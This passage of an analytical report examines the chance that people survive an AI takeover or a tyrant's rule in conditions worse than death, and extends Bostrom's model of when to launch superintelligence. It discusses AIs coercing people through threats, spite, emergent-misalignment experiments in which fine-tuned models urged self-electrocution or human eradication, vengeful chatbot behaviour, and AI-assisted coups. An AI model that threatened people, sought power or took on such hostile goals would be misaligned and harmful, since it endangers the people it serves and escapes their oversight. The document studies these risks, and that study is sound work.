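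The usual objection is that a rational opponent wouldn't believe the threat, because carrying it out after it has failed would make the AI lose *C* and gain nothing. An AI could make the threat believable by committing itself in advance to carrying it out, for instance by changing its own goals. But its opponent could also commit itself in advance never to give in. Then *p* is zero, and nobody who knows about this commitment has a reason to threaten that opponent.

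The danger is that both sides commit themselves before either learns what the other has done. DiGiovanni notes that AIs would have a strong incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves everyone worse off, but so do countries, and they still go to war. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, or be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to make disastrous mistakes with commitments and threats, and that an AI able to seize power would probably be smart enough to avoid such mistakes. His point applies less to two equally smart AIs, since each would be trying to outwit the other.

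The route also depends on several powerful AIs existing at once, with at least one on people's side. If the first superintelligence quickly gains complete control, it has nobody left to threaten.

### Spite

An AI might come to want people to suffer as an end in itself. DiGiovanni suggests two ways this could happen. First, an AI could imitate the anger and revenge in human writing, which contains a great deal of both. Bing's chatbot had already behaved vengefully towards users by 2023. Second, if developers rank AIs against each other and keep the winners, an AI can do as well by lowering a rival's score as by raising its own, so training may favour AIs that want to harm others. Some economists and biologists think that human spite evolved in much the same way.

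The most relevant experiments are on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that receives extra training on a narrow task starts to behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humans.

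In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also asked 12 other models to complete sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. None of the training examples were about betrayal or revenge.

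But only 2 of the 12 models, both very large, showed the effect consistently. It also appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task. In 5 of the 7 training runs where it occurred, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured anti-human sentiment separately from seven other kinds of bad behaviour. They trained eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and asked them questions outside the subject of the training. Their score is the change in the rate of bad answers as a share of the most it could have risen:

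(rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A model that went from 10% anti-human answers to 55% would score 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The average score for anti-human sentiment was 0.46 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.07 for Gemma-4-31B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training may have had little effect on it. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive.

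Researchers disagree about what these results mean. One explanation is that the extra training brings out a villainous character the model learned from human writing, which an AI might then carry into everything it does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that how closely a question resembled the training data largely predicted how evil the model's answer would be, and that the effect was fundamentally different from a change of character. Changing what models read about AI early in training didn't prevent the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where four models given different material all became misaligned after the harmful training.

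These experiments show that hostility to people can appear in a model unintentionally, which makes this route harder to dismiss. They don't show that an AI would stay hostile for centuries. The models produced hostile text in answer to short prompts, and other AI models graded it. Some of the worst answers called for killing everyone, and an AI that acted on those would raise the probability of extinction, *x*, rather than that of bad survival, *h*. A wish to see someone beg is closer to what bad survival requires, because the person has to be alive to beg.

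Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are much less likely in AIs than in humans. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely. He admits that future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that don't involve kindness. He expects this training to produce a drive to finish work efficiently, which could make an AI ruthless but would give it no reason to torment anyone.

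### An obedient AI and a cruel ruler

People could be kept alive in conditions worse than death even if alignment succeeds, if the person in charge is cruel. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could have people watched, imprisoned and kept alive for as long as the ruler liked. In *‘S-risks’*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a permanent totalitarian dictatorship in which people suffer indefinitely as a possible outcome worse than extinction. It adds that AI and better surveillance may concentrate power among whoever controls them.

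Davidson has also studied how AI could help very small groups seize power, and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people have sometimes refused or changed sides. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their loyalty. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, but the people best placed to remove that training might be the ones who wanted the coup.

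A ruler who came to power this way might well be worse than the average person. Davidson thinks someone willing to take over the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. DiGiovanni reports that these traits tend to occur with sadism, and that people who have them may be unusually good at gaining power. But ordinary vindictiveness might be enough to make a ruler inflict long suffering. Many people think those who do terrible things deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter others, especially if they belong to a hostile group. A ruler who felt this way about political opponents could punish them for centuries and believe it was just.

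The main reason for optimism is that someone who ruled the world and had amazing technology could give everyone else a comfortable life while giving up almost nothing. Even a selfish ruler with only a little goodwill might do so, if only for the gratitude. Dictators have often been cruel for practical reasons, such as frightening rivals, extracting taxes or getting work done. Davidson notes that someone with this much power would have less reason to mistreat anyone for gain, and might behave better once their power was secure.

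Abundance satisfies a wish for wealth much better than a wish to dominate. Kings have demanded that people bow and use grand titles, which made nobody richer. A ruler who wants to feel superior cares about the gap between themselves and everyone else, and making everyone comfortable doesn't widen it. Rulers have also treated people they hated dreadfully while leaving most of their subjects to live ordinary, if poor, lives. A ruler with unlimited wealth could do both more easily. The optimistic argument therefore works well for the general population, but not for a ruler's enemies or anyone whose humiliation the ruler enjoys.

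An estimate depends heavily on how many people a ruler mistreats. Suppose a ruler torments one person in ten thousand, or about 800,000 people. At *s* = 1 for 1,400 years, each of them loses 1,440 good years, as in the earlier calculation. The average loss across everyone alive is only 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. If the ruler torments one person in ten, the average is 144 years, more than three times what people would lose if everyone died. An estimate of *h* for rulers therefore needs to include the share of people they would mistreat as well as the chance that they gain power.

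An estimate also needs to allow for how long a tyrant would rule. Tyrannies have usually ended or softened when the tyrant died or lost a war. A ruler who controlled the only superintelligence would have no foreign rivals, and medicine that stopped ageing would also keep the ruler from dying of old age. The regime could still become milder if the ruler got bored of cruelty or had a change of heart over the centuries, but nobody else could force that change.

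Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because humans are more likely to be sadistic or vengeful. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average. They could be right about the average while Davidson is right about the worst cases. An AI takeover might be worse on average because it is more likely to kill everyone, whereas a human ruler is more likely to keep people alive and to want some of them to suffer.

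## How probable are such outcomes judged to be?

Many people have estimated how likely AI is to kill everyone, and a few have estimated how many people would survive an AI takeover. Hardly anyone has estimated *h*, the probability of bad survival. One figure, 1 in 30,000, comes from a comment thread and covers only one route to bad survival. Estimates of deaths and of takeover can help narrow *h* down, but only if we keep track of which outcome each one refers to.

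### How many people would survive a takeover

The most detailed estimate is Ryan Greenblatt's for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about 50% of the people now alive to die, and he thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies. These figures don't account for how likely such a takeover is. The 50% is an average death toll, which could result from an even chance of everyone or nobody dying, or from the certain death of half of humanity.

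The first of three causes of death Greenblatt considers is environmental damage from the AI's industry. He thinks it is 85% likely that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at about 20%, for example because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never acts on the motive. The chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or roughly 70%. After also allowing for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that this damage kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

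The second cause is an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Greenblatt thinks this adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. The third is the takeover itself, since killing people may help an AI win or stay in power. If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The chances of extinction add up to 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is

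0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

He describes all this as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills most people to perhaps 35%.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a similar number for a different event. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, which would include a takeover that killed three billion people and spared five billion. He thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide who wins and no side could slow down for humans without risking defeat. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his guess of a 22% chance of takeover, with 15 percentage points from AIs that people build and 7 from smarter AIs that those AIs build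 later. He also gives an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover, which is again half of all takeovers.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any AI takeover to leave no survivors. A list of individual estimates from SSC Podcast (2023) puts Yudkowsky's overall probability of an AI catastrophe at over 90%, but this isn't his probability of death given a takeover. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares was less certain than his title implies. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about which of these was more likely, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. He also counts it as death if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation.

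Greenblatt's readers mostly attacked his claim that AIs are likely to have a slight motive to keep people alive and that this would be enough to save them. One put the chance that AIs would care about us even a little at 10–15% at most. Another compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. Likewise, the reader argued, an AI could mildly prefer that people live and still never choose to save them, because the delay would lose it a galaxy it wanted more. Greenblatt replied that he means a kind of caring that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of whatever it had, however much that was. He thinks most people care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader answered that people may be unusual in this.

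Another critic expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because people would fight back and an AI able to kill half of them could usually kill the rest. This critic's figures imply that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. But the critic gives a single probability, 29%, that covers both extinction and a future in which the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo, and estimating *h* requires a separate probability for each.

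### Survivors who are not suffering

On Greenblatt's original figures, half of humanity survives a takeover, but that half is not an estimate of *h*. He mentions outcomes worse than death in a footnote and gives them no probability, and most of his reasons for expecting survivors are also reasons to expect the AI to treat them tolerably.

He attributes about 40% of the chance that an AI keeps people alive to its own concern for them. He means respect for what existing people want, and an AI with that motive wouldn't keep them in misery. A commenter on Soares's post similarly expects AIs to pick up a respect for boundaries from human culture. Such an AI would leave people alone, though perhaps only in a small corner of the universe with no room to grow.

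The other 60% comes from trade, in which another powerful party offers the AI something in return for sparing us. That party might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets, or a distant one that it can never contact, if each side can predict what the other would do in return for cooperation. How people lived would then depend on what the other party wanted. One reader suggested that some would want us kept in a pleasant zoo, and others would want frozen copies of us to study. A person who is frozen and never revived feels nothing and scores zero, the same as someone who died.

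Another reader thought that many people, especially religious people who hope for an afterlife, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than death. That may well be true, but it describes how they would feel about the prospect, and they might find the life itself dull or even enjoy it.

Christiano's figures show how much the distinction matters. He gives takeover a 22% chance and most people dying in one an 11% chance, which leaves 11% for takeovers that most people survive. If all of those takeovers counted as bad survival, *h* would be as large as the chance of mass death. If only one in fifty of them led to lasting misery, *h* from this source would be about 0.2%. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt has given a figure for that fraction. One person who published similar guesses thought that in about half of takeovers many people would live reasonable lives, but we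 still can't tell from this how many of the rest would be dead.

### Where 1 in 30,000 comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the number that comes closest to an estimate of *h*. He gave it in the comments on *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a post about whether a bug like the one that reversed the goal of OpenAI's language model could occur in a far more powerful AI.

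One commenter replied that developers would turn the system off, as OpenAI had, before it learned enough to stop them. Kokotajlo said this lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten. When the commenter asked where he had started, he admitted he hadn't had a specific number in mind but would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing that by ten gives 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000.

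Kokotajlo argued against going much lower because the bug had already happened once, in an important system at a major company. He thought greater care in future might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of a thousand. The other commenter estimated the chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. They put it at under one in a million, and said they would have gone lower still if they weren't generally wary of very small numbers. This estimate assumes that the bug has occurred, and it concerns death, so it doesn't directly contradict Kokotajlo's figure.

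A third participant thought the danger was close to zero because the AI would need a nearly perfect description of what people value, with only the sign reversed. An AI with a poor description would just use people as fuel and building material.

The estimate of 1 in 30,000 for *h* could be too high, because an AI with a reversed goal might mostly torment digital minds and kill the people alive today. It could also be too low if other routes matter, since it leaves out cruel rulers, threats between AIs, spite and every near miss except a reversed sign. The figure is one person's reconstruction of a hunch, so it is little more than evidence that someone who has thought about the subject didn't consider the risk negligible.

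### Surveys and forecasts

Larger groups have given estimates too, but usually for extinction alone or for extinction and other disasters together. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports the results of a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT was released, in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of prediction, tried to persuade each other. The experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. They differed so much from the tournament's participants that we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wider question.

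A 2022 survey asked AI researchers an even wider question. According to Manifold, a prediction market site, their median estimate was 5% for an "extremely bad outcome (e.g., human extinction)" and 5–10% for extinction itself. Extinction can't be more likely than a category that includes it, and this category must also include any lasting mass suffering. The researchers may have read the first question as another way of asking about extinction. Either way, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how likely they thought it was that people would survive in extremely bad conditions.

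Some participants in a later survey in the same series complained about it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is important to know what AI researchers think about the danger. Van Erven's complaint would apply even more strongly to a survey about people surviving in misery. Respondents can roughly imagine everyone being dead without knowing the cause, but to judge whether survivors would be miserable, they need to know who or what is keeping those survivors alive, and why.

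Of these studies, a project by the Forecasting Research Institute came closest to asking about the quality of survivors' lives. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 forecasters and experts tried to find out why they disagreed about AI. The sceptical and concerned groups remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will have severe negative effects within a thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

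Severe negative effects included extinction and large falls in population as well as very low wellbeing, so the 30% and 40% can't be used for *h*. Very low wellbeing meant a median life evaluation below 4 out of 10. In the surveys that compare life with death or non-existence, people put the neutral point between 0.56 and 2.54, so a world with a median of 3.5 would count as very low wellbeing even though most people's lives were better than death. The definition also excludes some cases of bad survival, because the median can be above 4 while a minority suffers horribly.

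Informal polls have the same gap. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, ranks a "suffering catastrophe" as worse than extinction but doesn't ask how likely one is. Twelve people gave a median of 15% for mass loss of life if someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do most of what people can). Five to seven people, possibly including some of the same twelve, gave 15% for disempowerment without mass death. About 80% of those who answered a question on definitions didn't count disempowerment as doom. *Varieties of doom* divides the idea into seven layers, the mildest of which is a world where machines satisfy every human desire better than other people can. Someone's "probability of doom" may therefore include outcomes in which billions of people live comfortably, or it may exclude them.

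Another possible source of evidence is reference classes, or groups of past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI. Examples include the spread of humans among other animals and the invention of dangerous technologies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff combined many of these classes. The average chance of extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method, while the average share of humanity's resources under AI control was 16–26%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover, but the results suggest that AIs could end up controlling much of what people now control without killing everyone.

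Humans' treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent that these figures don't capture. Humans have driven some species extinct, and they keep billions of chickens and pigs in terrible conditions. But people keep those animals for meat and eggs, while the animals they have no use for mostly lose their habitat. An AI with good robots would have no comparable use for humans.

### Would an AI's goals involve people at all?

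Some people think *h* must be tiny because so few possible goals involve keeping anyone alive to suffer. The simplest version of this argument assumes every possible goal is equally likely, because we know nothing about which one an AI will have. Only a minute fraction of possible goals concern humans, and only a fraction of those require human misery.

Ignorance alone gives us no reason to divide the possibilities one way rather than another. If we divide goals into those that involve people and those that don't, each group gets a probability of 50%. If we divide outcomes into happy people, miserable people and no people, misery gets a third. Both divisions are arbitrary, and so is giving every conceivable goal equal weight. A reader of Redwood Research objected that weighting goals equally is like assuming developers pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Developers are trying to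 build something that resembles a human mind, which makes some minds far more likely than others.

A more careful version uses a *simplicity prior*, under which each extra bit of information needed to describe a goal halves its probability. Making paperclips takes few bits to describe. Keeping particular people alive, conscious and miserable seems to take many more, because the description has to specify what counts as a person, as consciousness and as suffering. If it takes 200 more bits, the goal is 2²⁰⁰ times less likely, or more than 10⁶⁰ times. It would then be too unlikely to matter, however much people alive today could suffer.

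But the number of bits depends on the language of the description. It takes very many bits to describe a human being in the language of physics. An AI that has read most of what people have written already has concepts of people, pain and punishment, and could form a goal out of them in few bits. If the misery goal takes 20 more bits than the paperclip goal, it is about a million times less likely, and if it takes 10 more, only about a thousand times. Nobody knows how to measure the difference for a future AI, so the argument can't establish that *h* is negligible.

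One reader gave a 30% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would produce a future worse than an empty universe, because developers train AIs on targets that are close to human values but don't match them. Someone else in the discussion gave a good reply. An AI that cared only about paperclips would also be excellent at predicting humans, so learning about people from human data doesn't mean having goals about them. Even if the AI's goals were somehow related to people, the reply continued, far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones would satisfy them. Building a conscious mind is complicated, and an AI would usually have no need to. One of Greenblatt's readers similarly pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy some of the wish for a pet.

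This reply is more convincing for the distant future than for people alive today, who are already conscious and don't have to be built. An AI with some use for people could start with the eight billion alive now, at least until it had made something that suited it better. How long anyone suffered would depend heavily on how quickly it could do that.

Even so, training on human data raises the chance of survival much more than the chance of misery. Since developers reward AIs for kindness, any goals an AI has about people are more likely to be a distorted form of kindness than a wish to see people suffer. Arguments about random goals also don't apply to a cruel human ruler with an obedient AI, because the ruler has human motives.

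### Multiplying the steps

Without a direct estimate of *h*, we can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. For AI takeovers, the steps are that AI gains control, that people survive, that survivors' lives are below the neutral point, and that their lives stay below it for a long time. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The values in this example are illustrative and don't come from any source.

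| Step | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains control | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| People survive | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Their lives are below neutral | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| This lasts a long time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Product (*h*) | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 26 |

A reasonable person could hold any of the individual values, and most change by a factor of two to five from one column to the next. Yet the highest product is more than 1,500 times the lowest. The first two steps account for a factor of about 13 and the last two for a factor of 120, although almost all the published argument is about the first two.

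The steps also depend on each other, so we can't multiply values taken from different authors. If people survive mainly because the AI is kind, as Greenblatt expects, the third value, the probability that survivors are miserable, should be low. Someone who thinks kindness is very unlikely should give a lower probability to survival and a higher one to misery among the few survivors, because an AI that isn't kind would need some other reason to keep them alive. A long duration is more likely if the AI values people's survival for its own sake than if it needs workers only until it has enough robots.

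The risk from rulers needs a separate calculation because it also depends on the share of people they would mistreat. Christiano gives a 15% chance that humanity ruins its future in some way other than takeover or extinction. His examples include a permanent dystopia, people driving themselves crazy, and people making unwise commitments. If a third of this, 5%, is the chance of a lasting dictatorship, and the dictator torments one person in ten thousand, then any given person alive today has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being a victim. If the dictator torments one person in ten, the chance is 1 in 200, more than three times the middle figure for AI takeovers.

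## Would counting them change whether or when to build advanced AI?

Counting bad survival can reverse the case for launching superintelligence, but only if it is likely enough, given how bad it would be. In Bostrom's model, people either die in the launch or live for 1,400 good years. Adding bad survival as a third outcome shows roughly how likely it would have to be to reverse the case. This extension is this report's own illustration, not Bostrom's.

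### The three-outcome model

Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, leads to bad survival with probability *h*, and otherwise gives the average person 1,400 good years. Suppose also that bad survival lasts just as long, because medicine that keeps free people young would work on captives too. If each bad year is worth −*s*, the average person can expect

1,400 × (1 − *x* − *h*) − 1,400 × *s* × *h* = 1,400 × [1 − *x* − (1 + *s*)*h*]

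good years. Without bad survival, this would be 1,400 × (1 − *x*). In any of Bostrom's formulas that simply add up years, we can therefore include bad survival by replacing *x* with

*x* + (1 + *s*)*h*.

As in the formula for one person's loss, the 1 stands for the good years missed and the *s* for the suffering.

This *combined risk* can be greater than 1, since it isn't a probability. If *x* is 10%, *h* is 1% and *s* is 100, it comes to 0.1 + 1.01 = 1.11, and launching is worth −154 years to the average person, compared with zero if everyone were certain to die.

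Never launching gives the average person 40 years, so launching is better only if

*x* + (1 + *s*)*h* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

With *x* at 10%, launching stops being worthwhile when (1 + *s*)*h* exceeds about 0.871. The table gives the break-even values of *h*, with and without a 3% discount on future years.

| Severity (*s*) | Break-even *h*, no discounting | Break-even *h*, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
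| 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.86% | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 0.087% | 0.034% |

A severity of 100 means that someone would give up a good year to avoid three or four days of bad survival, and a severity of 1,000 means they would do so to avoid about nine hours.

Discounting lowers the break-even values, even though it makes distant suffering count for less. It shrinks the good future by the same proportion as the bad one, from 1,400 years to about 32.6, while the ordinary life that people risk by launching shrinks only from 40 years to 18.2. People then have much less to gain from a launch, so a smaller chance of disaster is enough to make it a bad choice.

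Estimates of *h* are too uncertain to show which side of these thresholds we are on. The illustrative figures for AI takeovers ran from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 26, with a middle figure of 1 in 670. At 1 in 670 and without discounting, launching is worthwhile unless *s* is above about 580. At 1 in 26, an *s* of 22 is enough to rule it out. At Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000, *s* would have to be near 26,000 to rule out launching, which means people would give up a good year to avoid twenty minutes of bad survival. Someone who thinks his figure covers all the risk could therefore include bad survival and still agree with Bostrom about launching.

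The break-even values also depend on how long the suffering lasts. If bad survival at a severity of 100 ends after an ordinary 40 years, launching remains worthwhile until *h* reaches about 23%, compared with 0.86% if the suffering lasts 1,400 years. With a 3% discount rate, the shorter duration raises the break-even value only from 0.34% to 0.6%.

### If the good years are also far better

In the calculations so far, a year after a successful launch is worth the same as an ordinary good year now. If technology can make suffering a hundred times as intense as ordinary life is good, it might do the same for happiness. If good years after a successful launch are also worth 100 each, the break-even value for *s* = 100 returns to about 45%, almost exactly what it was when both were worth 1.

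More generally, if a good year after the launch is worth *q*, the condition becomes

*x* + (1 + *s*/*q*)*h* < 1 − 40/(1,400 × *q*).

The model is therefore sensitive to the ratio of *s* to *q*, which compares how bad the worst years are with how good the best years are. In Bostrom's version, quality hardly matters once it is high. Raising it from twice to ten times that of present life raises the tolerable risk of extinction only from 98.6% to 99.7%. With bad survival at *s* = 100, the same change raises the break-even *h* from 1.7% to 8.2%.

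This restores the case for launching only if a typical year after success would be a hundred times as good as a good year now. An occasional hour of bliss would not be enough, because *q*, like *s*, is an average over whole years.

### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

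*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly risk of death, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The initial risk of catastrophe is *p*, and *r* is the rate at which it falls, which is about 0.105 if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. To include bad survival, we can set *p* equal to *x* + (1 + *s*)*h*, provided both risks fall at the same rate.

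Suppose *x* starts at 20%, *s* is 100, and both risks fall by a tenth each year. The best delay is 0.7 years if there is no chance of bad survival, 4.6 years if *h* starts at 0.1%, and 18 years if it starts at 1%.

In all three cases, the best time to launch by the formula is when the combined risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose their chance of a long life. The two effects roughly cancel out, so waiting longer gains nothing.

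During an 18-year delay, about 36% of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes. The delay is still worthwhile in the model, because an immediate launch is worth −294 years to the average person, while a launch after 18 years is worth about 745, including the years lived before it.

The speed of safety research affects these results as much as *h* does.

| Yearly fall in both risks | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 1% |
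|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch immediately | Launch immediately | 55 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 4.6 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

If research removes at least half of the risk each year, counting bad survival adds less than three years to the recommended delay. Bostrom expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system, so his advice to reach that stage and then pause could still hold after adding *h*, with a somewhat longer pause. But if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, a 1% chance of bad survival changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 55 years, by which time three quarters of the people now alive would be dead.

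The best delay can change a lot because the average person loses little by waiting longer than the formula recommends. One of Bostrom's readers reran the model without bad survival, for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy was still 1,008 years. For people who care only about themselves, a 0.4% chance of bad survival at *s* = 100 would lengthen the best delay as much.

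Nobody can measure *h* precisely enough to choose between these delays. In one version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of catastrophe. He notes that these tests usually couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less useful for distinguishing an *h* of 0.1% from one of 1%, which is the difference between waiting 4.6 years and 18.

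### When waiting does not make people safer

The delay formula assumes that *h* falls along with *x*. That is plausible for bad survival under a misaligned AI, since research that makes AIs do what people intend should prevent many of the mistakes that could lead to it. It is much less plausible for bad survival under a cruel ruler, whose AI does exactly what it is told and so would pass every test of whether it obeys.

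If *h* stays at 0.1% while *x* falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 1.7 years instead of 4.6, because waiting still makes extinction less likely but no longer makes bad survival less likely. If *h* starts at 0.1% and rises by more than about 4% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because the growing risk of tyranny outweighs the benefit of safety research. If *h* stays at 1%, in the model it is best never to launch, since even a launch with no risk of extinction would have a negative expected value.

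Successful alignment could make matters worse. At *s* = 100, building an obedient superintelligence is worse for the average person than extinction if more than about 1% of the people alive would become victims of whoever controls it. Lowering *x* would then do harm unless something else limited what those in control could do with the system.

Delay might give legislatures time to pass laws against secret control of AI, and give countries time to agree on how to share power over superintelligence before anyone has it. But a pause without this political work would not reduce the danger, however much alignment research people did.

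A pause might also increase the danger, depending on who imposes it. In one of the three kinds Bostrom compares, a leading developer uses up its lead over competitors by taking extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates current leads at only a few months.

A government could instead impose a moratorium, which could last longer but would increase the risks of militarisation and of a coup by people already in office. If the moratorium exempted national security, AI development would move into military projects with less transparency and democratic oversight. An international ban with good inspections might prevent that, but the body enforcing it might eventually become a global totalitarian system. If enforcement were weak, development could continue in the least cooperative countries.

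A few extra months of delay might be possible without new state powers, but a government or an international body would almost certainly have to enforce a delay of 18 years. So the larger *h* is, the more the model relies on the kinds of pause that could lead to tyranny.

One reader called most of Bostrom's warnings about pauses straw men. The reader pointed out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without this having led to global totalitarianism, and argued that controlling large data centres should be no harder. That seems right for now, because training the most capable systems takes large, visible facilities, but it would become less true over a long pause if hardware and algorithms kept improving. Bostrom imagines a ban that lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware. Enforcing it would then mean monitoring ordinary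 computers.

The people deciding when to launch may also face different risks from everyone else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Fear of being tormented by a misaligned AI should make such people more careful. But someone who expects to control the AI has no reason to fear their own tyranny, so this part of *h* would restrain others but not the person most likely to cause it. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* adds that Western political leaders tend to be old, and that older leaders have an extra incentive to rush because they have fewer years left to benefit.

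### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if everyone dies and more to gain from good health and abundance. The old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

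All of this ranks people by how well off they are without superintelligence. A captive in bad survival might be worse off than anyone alive now, so her suffering should get more priority than any present hardship. If we give triple weight to all welfare below the neutral point, a severity of 10 counts as 30, and with *x* at 10% the break-even value of *h* falls from 7.9% to 2.8%.

The extra weight also applies to people who are suffering now and whom superintelligence could help. Suppose that 2% of people would otherwise spend their remaining 40 years at a severity of 0.5. Tripling the weight of their suffering adds 0.8 years per person to the case for launching. Tripling the weight of bad survival, at a severity of 10 and an *h* of 1%, adds 280 years to the case against it. The two additions are about equal when *h* is 1 in 30,000. On this comparison, the extra weight would favour speed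 only if bad survival were very unlikely or much milder than assumed here.

Someone with little time left has less to lose than others only if the worst outcome is death. If a hostile AI cured a dying patient and imprisoned her, she could lose as much as a healthy teenager. Suppose a person expects to live another five years, with *x* again starting at 20%, *s* at 100 and both risks falling by a tenth each year. If *h* is 0.1%, she should want an immediate launch, while the average person should prefer to wait 4.6 years. If *h* is 1%, she should want to wait nearly six years, although she would probably die before then.

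A prioritarian could reply that we should give priority to people with the worst *prospects*, whatever happens to them later. If everyone has the same chance of becoming a captive, the old and sick still have the worst prospects today. This version supports Bostrom's conclusion unless *h* is so large that launching has a negative expected value for them too. The other version gives priority to whoever ends up worst off. It seems closer to why people care about the badly off, since we don't think a person's misery is less urgent just because she once had the same chances as everyone else.

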